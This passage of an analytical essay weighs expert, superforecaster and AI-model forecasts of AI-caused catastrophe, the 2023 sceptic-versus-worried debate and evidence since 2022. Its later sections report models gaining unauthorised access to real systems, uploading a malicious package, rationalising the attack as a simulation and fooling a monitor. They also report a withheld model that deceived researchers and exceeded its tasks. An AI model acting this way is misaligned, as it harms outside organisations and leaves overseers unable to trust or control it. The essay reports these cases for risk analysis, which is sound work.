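The odds of a catastrophe by 2100 are 5.4 times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. This is close to the factor of five in the biology study, although the outcomes are very different. The comparison is easier to interpret than the tournament's results because the same panel considered the same outcome under both assumptions. The factor shows how much the experts think the pace of AI matters, but not what base rate they started from. The 2 percent isn't an estimate of the risk without advanced AI, because even the slow scenario includes decades of further progress after 2030.

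The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the same outcome at 12 percent, compared with the panel's 5 percent. The earlier figure came from 30 volunteers, and the panel is a different group, so the lower median doesn't show that any experts became less worried.

The institute's summary gives no superforecaster median for an AI-caused global catastrophe, so the nearest comparison is the 2.13 percent from 2022. It does include their forecasts for a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters thought this likely, giving it a 70 percent chance, compared with 62 percent from the experts and 35 percent from the public.

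In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt people to introduce protections before a larger one killed 10 percent of humanity. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who rated his premises disagreed about much the same thing.

The panel also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts this at 15 percent by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30 percent. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. One forecaster might therefore count an engineered plague or a nuclear war as AI-caused while another would not, which makes their percentages harder to compare.

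The panel's figures are for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which would leave billions of people alive, so none of them should be compared with the 0.1 percent from the survival record. Someone could accept the panel's 5 percent and still think extinction is very unlikely. In the tournament, the AI experts put extinction at a quarter of their figure for catastrophe, and the superforecasters put it at less than a fifth of theirs. Applying those fractions to the panel's 5 percent would give about 1 percent for extinction, but the panel made no such forecast.

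### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. It uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The dashboard reports the median of their answers, weighting each model equally.

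On 10 September, the models' forecasts for an AI-caused global catastrophe were 0.01 percent within a year, 0.47 percent by the end of 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. Their forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 19 percent. Their odds for an AI-caused catastrophe this century are about 2.7 times the human experts'. The annual risk implied by the models' forecasts isn't constant either. It averages about 0.3 percent between 2030 and 2050, and about half that afterwards.

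The institute also asks how the risk depends on AI progress over the next six months. Each model predicts the highest score on the index at the end of that period, then forecasts the risk assuming a higher or lower score than expected. Assuming a score at the 75th percentile of the model's prediction made the forecast chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47 percent to about 0.67 percent. This adjustment is modest, but six months of slightly faster progress is also much weaker evidence than the panel's rapid scenario.

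The main reason to take these forecasts seriously is that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability. But accuracy on questions that resolve soon may not carry over to forecasts about the rest of the century. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

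One likely reason is that a forecaster can do well on short-term questions by assuming that things will stay roughly as they are. Elections, prices and wars provide plenty of past cases, and most dramatic events don't happen in any given year. The same assumption produces low estimates of catastrophe whether or not the risk is low. Believers in the constant-risk hypothesis and the threshold hypothesis could therefore get identical scores until AI surpasses people.

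The models' forecasts are also not independent of the human ones. The models were probably trained on text that includes Ord's estimate, Carlsmith's report and the tournament results, so a figure near 10 percent may partly repeat what people have already written. The models also disagree with one another about the chance of a catastrophe by 2050, which Opus 5 put at 1.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 7.5 percent. Their odds differ by a factor of about five, as much as the human experts' odds for the same date differ between slow and rapid AI progress.

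## How far named evidence would move sceptics and the worried

A person's estimate that the risk from AI is 3 percent doesn't tell us what evidence would change their mind. After the 2022 tournament, some readers also suspected that the superforecasters had given low figures because they had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute examined both issues in its 2023 debate between 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. It asked them to find cruxes, which are events that would change their forecasts for the rest of the century. Most of these events would have to happen before 2030.

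### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers found this second group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs every two weeks for video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Misunderstanding therefore probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed, though Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper kind of understanding might take longer.

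The forecasts were about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An economy of that size would be about 99 percent smaller than today's.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
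|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The worried group's median odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. The debate accounted for little of this small convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Another lowered theirs from 22.9 to 17.5 percent after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species was less bleak than expected. Among the sceptics, five forecasts went up, four went down, and one changed only to correct a typing error.

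### What the two groups agreed on

The sceptics' median chance of powerful AI by 2100 was 90 percent, compared with 88 percent for the worried group, so doubt about the technology doesn't explain why the sceptics were near 0.1 percent. The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields.

The two groups also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm at some point in the next 1,000 years. Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a world in which people in the typical country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. The groups disagreed mainly about when such harm would happen.

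| Period | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40 percent, not 30. Each is the median of a separate list of answers, and the person in the middle of one list may not be in the middle of another.

The sceptics expected AI to take much longer to become dominant than the worried group did, but they didn't expect it to be harmless. The median worried participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450 and three sceptics said never. Some sceptics argued that robots would lag behind software, and that a few important tasks would still need people, as driving has. The sceptics also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful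 AI but not use it widely, compared with 4 percent from the worried group.

On extinction, the groups differed most about whether AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100. The worried group's median probability for this was 12 percent, about 800 times the sceptics'. Its median for people using AI to cause extinction was 0.5 percent, about 18 times the sceptics'.

### Blake and Wesley argue about the prior

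Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether extinction or survival was the extraordinary claim. Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at about 0.1 percent, argued about this on a call with Wesley, who was in the worried group.

Wesley compared humanity to a driver whose accelerator has jammed. The driver is still steering, but the car keeps getting faster while the driver's reactions stay the same. A forecaster who relied on the record would predict no crash because there hasn't been one so far. Wesley couldn't say exactly how the driver would die, but expected it to happen unless someone fixed the engine.

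Blake wouldn't have been surprised by a crash either, but objected to predicting that it would come between mile 1 and mile 1.1. The 2100 deadline is about one human lifetime away, and Blake thought that expecting extinction in so short a stretch of geological time showed a bias towards our own importance. MacAskill doubts that we live at the hinge of history for a similar reason.

A narrow window is a good reason to doubt a forecast of something that could happen at any time, such as an asteroid strike, but a weaker one when the danger depends on a particular event that both sides expect within the window, as they did with powerful AI. Blake could still believe that AI would need many more decades to become deadly, and another of Blake's forecasts suggests this. On a different platform, Blake put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 4 percent, about 20 times the 0.2 percent given in this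 study for a catastrophe by 2100.

Wesley didn't insist on the century as the time frame, and asked Blake to imagine that a far more intelligent alien species had landed and wanted a different atmosphere. If Blake would still forecast from humanity's record, they disagreed about how much protection that record offers; if not, about whether AI would be like the aliens. Blake didn't settle on either answer, but then conceded that present safeguards looked inadequate and that better ones might not arrive in time. Wesley couldn't see how anyone who accepted this could put the risk at one in a thousand.

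The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley asked why people should survive in 99 percent of those outcomes, when almost any random arrangement of the atoms in the universe would contain no people.

That last argument proves too much, because it would have predicted extinction in every past century, and humanity has survived about 2,000 of them. But Blake needs some reason to think unforeseen outcomes will be as survivable after AI surpasses people as they were before, and the survival record can't provide one.

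### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might matter. They turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated the risk if it didn't happen, since the two risks, weighted by how likely each case is, have to average out to the person's overall forecast.

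The question whose answer would do most to reduce disagreement was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance and the median worried participant 25 percent.

The next table shows how the answers to this and seven other questions would affect each group's median forecast. The odds columns compare the forecast if the event happens by 2030 with the forecast if it doesn't.

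| Event | Sceptics, if no and if yes | Change in odds | Worried, if no and if yes | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three abilities | 0.10%, 1.0% | × 10 | 22.8%, 25% | × 1.1 |
| AI swings an election on its own initiative | 0.10%, 1.0% | × 10 | 20.9%, 20% | × 0.9 |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger | 0.10%, 1.3% | × 13 | 23.4%, 17% | × 0.7 |
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 0.02%, 1.0% | × 50 | 16.7%, 28% | × 1.9 |
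| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 0.10%, 0.10% | none | 32.4%, 6% | ÷ 7.5 |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.10%, 0.10% | none | 23.8%, 2% | ÷ 15 |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 0.12%, 0.20% | × 1.7 | 18.9%, 40% | × 2.9 |
| AI solves one of several famous problems in mathematics | 0.10%, 0.12% | × 1.2 | 23.8%, 20% | × 0.8 |

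These medians suggest that the sceptics' low prior wouldn't stop them from responding to evidence. One report from evaluators would raise their odds tenfold, which, measured in bits, is about half the evidence needed to get from 0.1 to 10 percent. The worried group cared more about progress in making AI safe.

Each group also gave great weight to changes of mind among people who shared its views. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants treated such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. That is sensible, but if a group made up mostly of superforecasters says it would worry once superforecasters worried, we still don't know what evidence would worry them.

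Six questions made no difference to the median forecaster in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4 percent a year, whether the US government would require tests before companies release AI systems, and whether researchers would publish four examples of AI systems pursuing subgoals such as gaining resources. One worried participant thought such examples would be too easy to produce to be strong evidence.

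### One finding, seven readers

The tenfold change is between the sceptics' median answers to two questions, which may come from different people, so it doesn't describe any particular sceptic. When Rosenberg and colleagues looked at how far individuals would move if evaluators found the three abilities, the median change among sceptics was from 0.1 to 0.25 percent, which multiplies the odds by only 2.5.

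Individuals varied enormously, as their forecasts on the same question show.

| Participant | Chance that evaluators find the abilities | Risk if they don't | Risk if they do | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.196% | 0.22% | × 1.1 |
| Flint, sceptic | 1% | 1.10% | 1.30% | × 1.2 |
| Gus, sceptic | 3.5% | 0.34% | 5% | × 16 |
| Kim, sceptic | 0.1% | 0.015% | 5% | × 350 |
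| Yael, worried | 31.5% | 19.4% | 30.5% | × 1.8 |
| Riley, worried | 55% | 23.9% | 35% | × 1.7 |
| Ume, worried | 6% | 64% | 3% | ÷ 57 |

If evaluators reported the three abilities, Yael's odds would change more than Blake's, even though Yael was already worried. Blake's forecasts imply that evaluators would report them in 16.5 percent of the worlds headed for catastrophe and 15 percent of the safe ones, so the report would be almost worthless to Blake as evidence. Kim's forecasts imply 25 percent and about 0.1 percent. Nearly all of the difference between the two sceptics comes from the second number, the false-alarm rate.

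Their comments fit these figures. Blake said evaluators might pressure a model into the behaviour during a test, and would have put a far lower probability on a model doing it unprompted in the real world. Eve, another sceptic, thought safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that it had happened. Kim also said much would depend on whether the result was real. But Kim imagined an AI spreading like a virus that nobody could detect, and thought that if this was possible by 2030, the following 70 years would be dangerous.

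Ume, whose overall forecast was 60 percent, would have found the same report very reassuring. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system with all three abilities would probably be clever enough to hide them, so a system that displayed them openly would most likely have safe goals.

Economic growth divided people in the same way. The organisers asked participants how their forecasts would change if world output rose 15 percent above its previous peak in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Vincent put the risk at 60 percent with such growth and 14 percent without it, because he thought useful AI and dangerous AI have a lot in common. Stella put it at 1 percent with such growth and 20 percent without it. The question excluded output from AI that people didn't control, so she took such growth as proof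 that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

### Why a sceptic can't expect to be persuaded

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't also think it likely that they will later put it at 1 percent. Their forecast today has to equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If q is the chance of later reaching 1 percent, and r is their average forecast in all other cases, then:

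0.1% = q × 1% + (1 − q) × r

Since r can't be negative, q can't be more than 10 percent. It reaches 10 percent only if r is zero, which means the sceptic would become certain of safety in every other case. If the forecast would otherwise fall only to 0.05 percent, q is about 5 percent. By the same reasoning, the chance of later reaching 10 percent is at most 1 in 100, and the chance of reaching 50 percent is at most 1 in 500.

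The rule holds because anyone who expects to be persuaded later has a reason to be partly persuaded now. One sceptic noticed this during the study, after starting with a forecast of 0.000001 percent. On a call, the sceptic said there was perhaps an even chance of changing that forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and then realised that it must already be too low. The sceptic raised it tenfold and eventually settled on 0.0001 percent.

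Other participants broke the rule without noticing. Someone might put the overall risk at 1 percent but give a 10 percent chance to an event that would raise it to 50 percent, which alone implies an overall risk of at least 5 percent. The organisers asked for corrections and dropped the six sets of forecasts, out of 647, that were still mathematically inconsistent.

Strong evidence can still take a sceptic from 0.1 to 10 percent in a day, as long as they had thought that evidence unlikely to appear. A worried person can consistently put a higher probability on a large change of mind. Someone at 20 percent, for example, can give a 60 percent chance of later falling to 1 percent, provided their forecast would average 48.5 percent in the other cases.

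The rule also means that any question will usually look unimportant to a sceptic if we count only the average change it would produce in their forecast. The organisers therefore also compared each question with a perfect one, whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe was going to happen. The median sceptic's own best question was worth 9.5 percent of a perfect one, compared with 5.3 percent for the median worried participant. Relative to the change their low forecasts allowed, the sceptics were at least as open to evidence as the worried group.

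### Why the best crux barely narrows the gap

Before the evaluators report, Blake's forecast is 0.2 percent and Yael's is 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. The gap would grow to about 30 points if the evaluators found the three abilities, because Yael's forecast would rise much more than Blake's, and would shrink to about 19 if they didn't. The organisers weighted these outcomes using a probability of about 22 percent for a positive finding, a compromise between the two forecasters' estimates. They concluded that learning the result would reduce the disagreement by about 5 percent on average, or a little over one percentage point.

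Even that small improvement depends on the compromise. Yael gives a positive finding a 31.5 percent chance, and on that estimate Yael's average forecast afterwards is 22.9 percent, the same as before. It falls only if a positive finding is less likely than Yael thinks, as the organisers assumed. The two would therefore converge mainly because Yael became less worried after years without the dangerous abilities, and hardly at all because Blake became more worried.

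Some answers would probably push people further apart. Riley put the risk at 30 percent, and would lower that to 15 percent if at least three of the five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, or raise it to 33.8 percent if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at almost zero either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not halve their estimates, so learning the answer would, on average, widen their disagreement by about 10 percent.

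Several cruxes together might change forecasts more than one would, but they overlap. An AI that can copy itself and escape shutdown is also more likely to cause a disaster, so a disaster would change forecasts less if that ability had already been found. The organisers didn't ask for forecasts that assumed several events at once.

In August 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a related study, *Conditional Trees*, which uses AI experts' forecasts to arrange events into a tree of conditional probabilities. The aim is to find the events from which we would learn most about the risk from AI. The 2023 organisers had considered some of these experts' suggestions for their own list. A tree can show how much a second warning adds to the first, but its probabilities are still people's guesses about how they would react.

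### Do people know what would move them?

A sample of twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed can't show how common either view is. Their ranking of the questions is also uncertain. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the participants, the worried group's top two questions stayed near the top, but much of the order below them appeared to be due to chance. The sceptics' top question, about superforecasters changing their minds, ranked above any given other question in only about three-quarters of the samples.

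There is also little evidence that people can accurately predict what they would believe after some future event. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, presents the collaboration as a study of the method's limits.

The participants' answers should be treated with caution, because the organisers asked about the pair of AI disasters twice and the forecasts moved in opposite directions. When the worried group spent ten minutes on the question, its median risk was 37 percent, well above its usual forecast. When participants spent about an hour on it, the median was 17 percent, below their usual forecast. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

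The worried participants also misjudged how much politics would affect their forecasts. They often expected particular AI policies to make little difference, but one of them went from 60 to 30 percent within the eight weeks, before most such policies existed, largely because the public and leading figures had started to take the danger seriously.

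## What AI's record since 2022 does to each view

Some of the events that forecasters tried to predict in 2022 and 2023 have now happened, so we can check whether people who relied on past rates predicted AI well, and whether AI systems have behaved as either side would have expected.

### How well did caution predict AI?

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute looked up the probabilities that participants had given to the actual outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

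| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

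We can treat the two sets of forecasts as rival theories of how fast AI would improve. Each of the four results was between 2.2 and 3.7 times as probable on the experts' theory. If the results were independent, together they would favour that theory by about 65 to 1. But better language models contributed to all four, so the right figure is probably much closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

The superforecasters were too cautious about AI, but not about new technology in general. Both they and the experts expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.6 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, which covered several subjects including AI, the two groups were about equally accurate.

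Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about slow trends or about rare events that didn't happen, and it would have missed all four of the AI results. Its success therefore gives less support than an optimist might think to the survival-based prior, which also assumes that the future will be like the past.

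Another simple rule, which extended the current trend, also did at least as well as individual forecasters. Even the groups' median forecasts, which were much more accurate than those of individuals, were not detectably more accurate than this rule. So anyone forecasting from the past has to decide what to extend. Extending the number of human extinctions gives zero, while extending the improvement in AI eventually gives machines more capable than people.

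In the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, one reader argued that a long argument is probably not good enough if it doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records. The 2025 review weakens that point, because the superforecasters' record on AI was worse than the experts'. The review also gives the other side little support, because accuracy didn't correlate with views on long-term risk, and the experts may be wrong about extinction even if they were less wrong about exam scores.

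### Does it matter that AI came faster?

Faster progress should worry sceptics only if they were relying on slow progress to keep people safe. The sceptics in the 2023 debate weren't relying on powerful AI failing to arrive, since they already gave it a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100. Even if their whole 0.12 percent risk depended on its arrival, certainty that it would arrive would raise the risk to only 0.13 percent.

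But they also expected a long delay between AI outperforming people at mental work and AI dominating the world. They put the chance of severe harm from AI, which includes outcomes much milder than extinction, at 7.6 percent before 2100 and 12 percent in the following century. If they came to expect everything a hundred years sooner, the harm they had expected next century would fall in this one, and their figure for this century would rise to about 20 percent. A sceptic who has misjudged the dates by that much could be wrong about this century's risk by a large factor.

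A sceptic can answer that the tests in the table don't measure this delay. An AI system could win every mathematics competition while robots still lagged far behind.

### Experts were surprised too

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems as the most important unsolved problems in mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent, and a quarter below 30 percent.

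It happened within about a year, in September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

If the experts had thought the chance of a solution was the same every year, a 60 percent chance by 2040 would mean about 6 percent a year. The most confident quarter would have expected at least 10 percent a year and the least confident quarter at most 2.4 percent, so a solution in the first year was more than four times as likely on the most confident experts' forecasts as on the least confident experts'. Most of the experts probably expected the chance to grow with time, which makes an early solution even more surprising.

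The panel had already begun to expect more from AI before the proof appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from mid-2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Panellists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups shrank by about half because the superforecasters' average rose more.

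The same survey asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. Task length is measured by the time a human expert takes. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster forecast was 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of an Anthropic model.

But people can expect AI to be powerful without expecting it to be disastrous. The superforecasters in that survey had raised their opinion of AI's importance more than the experts had, yet almost 70 percent of them thought its overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5 percent of the experts.

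### What has happened to the 2023 questions

The Navier–Stokes solution also settles a question from the 2023 debate about whether AI would solve one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics thought this more likely than the worried group did. The next table shows the median forecasts for this question and five others, with the closest available answer to each as of late 2026.

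| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Worried | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous problem in mathematics | 20% | 10% | Happened in September 2026 |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 33% | A model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench |
| A leading model shows it can deceive human experts for a sustained period | 5% | 15% | Reports of attempted deception in OpenAI's tests |
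| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | OpenAI withheld a model, which is a milder step |
| Evaluators find that leading models can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being switched off | 1% | 25% | Anthropic's models broke into real systems but didn't evade oversight |
| AI kills over 10,000 people or does over $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% | 17% | The break-ins were far smaller |

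AI has reached or nearly reached the milestones in the top two rows, which measure ability. These milestones have arrived more quickly than the other evidence, but neither group had expected them to change its view of the risk very much.

The question about evaluators mattered much more, especially to the sceptics. A finding would count only if an evaluator found all three abilities in real conditions or a close simulation. During one break-in, an Anthropic model tried and failed to find money to pay for a phone number, which was a small attempt at gathering resources. That falls far short of a system that can support itself and resist being switched off, but the deadline is still four years away.

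### Models that broke into real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' computers during tests. The company later found a fourth case. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

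In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a real security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described all of this as a simulation.

Anthropic at first took that reasoning at face value, but by September it had concluded that the model was interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and recklessness.

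A sceptic can point out that the models were told to attack something in these tests, with the usual safeguards turned off. Anthropic found no sign that any of them hid their actions, worked with other models or had goals beyond the exercise. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the test, where Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two later models. We would expect a few accidents like these even if AI turns out well, because companies would still build systems that can hack and would sometimes set up tests badly.

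Someone worried about AI can answer that the models behaved much as the theory predicts. Mythos 5 looked for money, accounts and access because they helped with the task it had been set, and it dismissed reasons to stop. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The company's pre-release tests hadn't revealed a problem this serious. One of its monitoring systems would also have missed the attack, because the monitor accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, and about 50 percent once researchers removed the written reasoning.

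To compare these readings, suppose incidents of this kind would happen in 90 percent of worlds headed for catastrophe. A sceptic might expect them in 75 percent of safe worlds too, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Someone who expected them in only 30 percent of safe worlds would get a ratio of 3.

| Starting estimate | After a ratio of 1.2 | After a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (median sceptic) | 0.14% | 0.36% |
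| 20% (median worried participant) | 23% | 43% |

The lower ratio is easier to defend for the break-ins alone, because the models were carrying out an attack that people had asked for. The main surprise was how readily they ignored signs that the targets were real. The failures of testing and monitoring are more troubling, because they bear on whether a company would notice a worse problem in time.

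The four cases together provide little more evidence than one would, because they all came from tests built by the same outside partner and depended on the same kind of mistake. Incidents elsewhere add more. OpenAI had disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the model Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access, so an accidental connection cannot be the explanation.

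The number of incidents is hard to interpret. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as bad, but fewer than 2 percent of the records contained enough signs of internet access for the company to review them further. Most of the records could not have contained an incident like these, because a model needs access to the outside world to attack it.

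### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI did catch a problem in testing before release. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

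The model's behaviour is a reason for more concern, but the company's decision to hold it back is a reason for less. Suppose companies would build a deceptive model like this in 90 percent of the worlds headed for catastrophe and 60 percent of the safe ones. Learning that a company built one would then multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.5. Suppose also that a company that finds such a model holds it back in half of the worlds headed for catastrophe and three-quarters of the safe ones. Learning that the company held it back would then multiply the odds by two-thirds, returning everyone's odds to where they started.

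Optimists have good reason to emphasise the decision. Many of them expect people to notice and respond to dangerous behaviour, and here a company gave up a planned launch before any disaster. If companies reliably do this, one of the main steps in the argument for catastrophe is much less likely to hold.

But the decision was also fairly easy, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and still had a new model to sell. We know less about what a company would do if holding back meant losing its lead for a year. A company also has to detect a problem before it can respond, and Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 had given no warning of how it would behave. A more capable model might deceive its testers successfully, and its launch would then go ahead.

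Withholding a model is a milder step than the one in the 2023 question, which was about developers disabling or destroying an expensive system because it had sought power. The median forecasts imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for this event in both the sceptical and the worried group. The two groups therefore treated it as almost equally strong evidence, although their estimates of the risk were more than a hundred times apart.

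### What the quiet years are worth

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe since 2022, but this barely favours the optimists, because almost nobody had predicted one so soon. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.01 percent, and the AI experts gave it 0.35 percent. If none occurs by then, someone who had split their trust equally between the two groups should raise the superforecasters' share to only 50.1 percent.

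The years since 2022 without a catastrophe would be better evidence against someone who had expected a 10 percent risk every year. At that risk, the chance of getting through four years is 66 percent, so surviving them favours, by about 1.5 to 1, a forecaster who expected no danger. It would take 22 years without a catastrophe to reach 10 to 1. Paul Christiano's estimate of around 10 percent is for the year beginning in November 2026, so earlier years don't test his view. A year without a catastrophe also wouldn't count for much against him if nobody built superintelligence during it.

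Smaller disasters could provide an answer sooner. The sceptics gave a 3 percent chance that AI would kill more than 10,000 people or do more than $10 billion of damage within three days by 2030, and the worried group gave 17 percent. Such a disaster is therefore nearly six times as likely on the worried group's forecast as on the sceptics', while its absence is 1.2 times as likely on the sceptics' forecast. But a disaster would be much better evidence that AI can do serious harm than that it will end humanity. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe would be 0.25 percent after one, compared with 0.10 percent without one.
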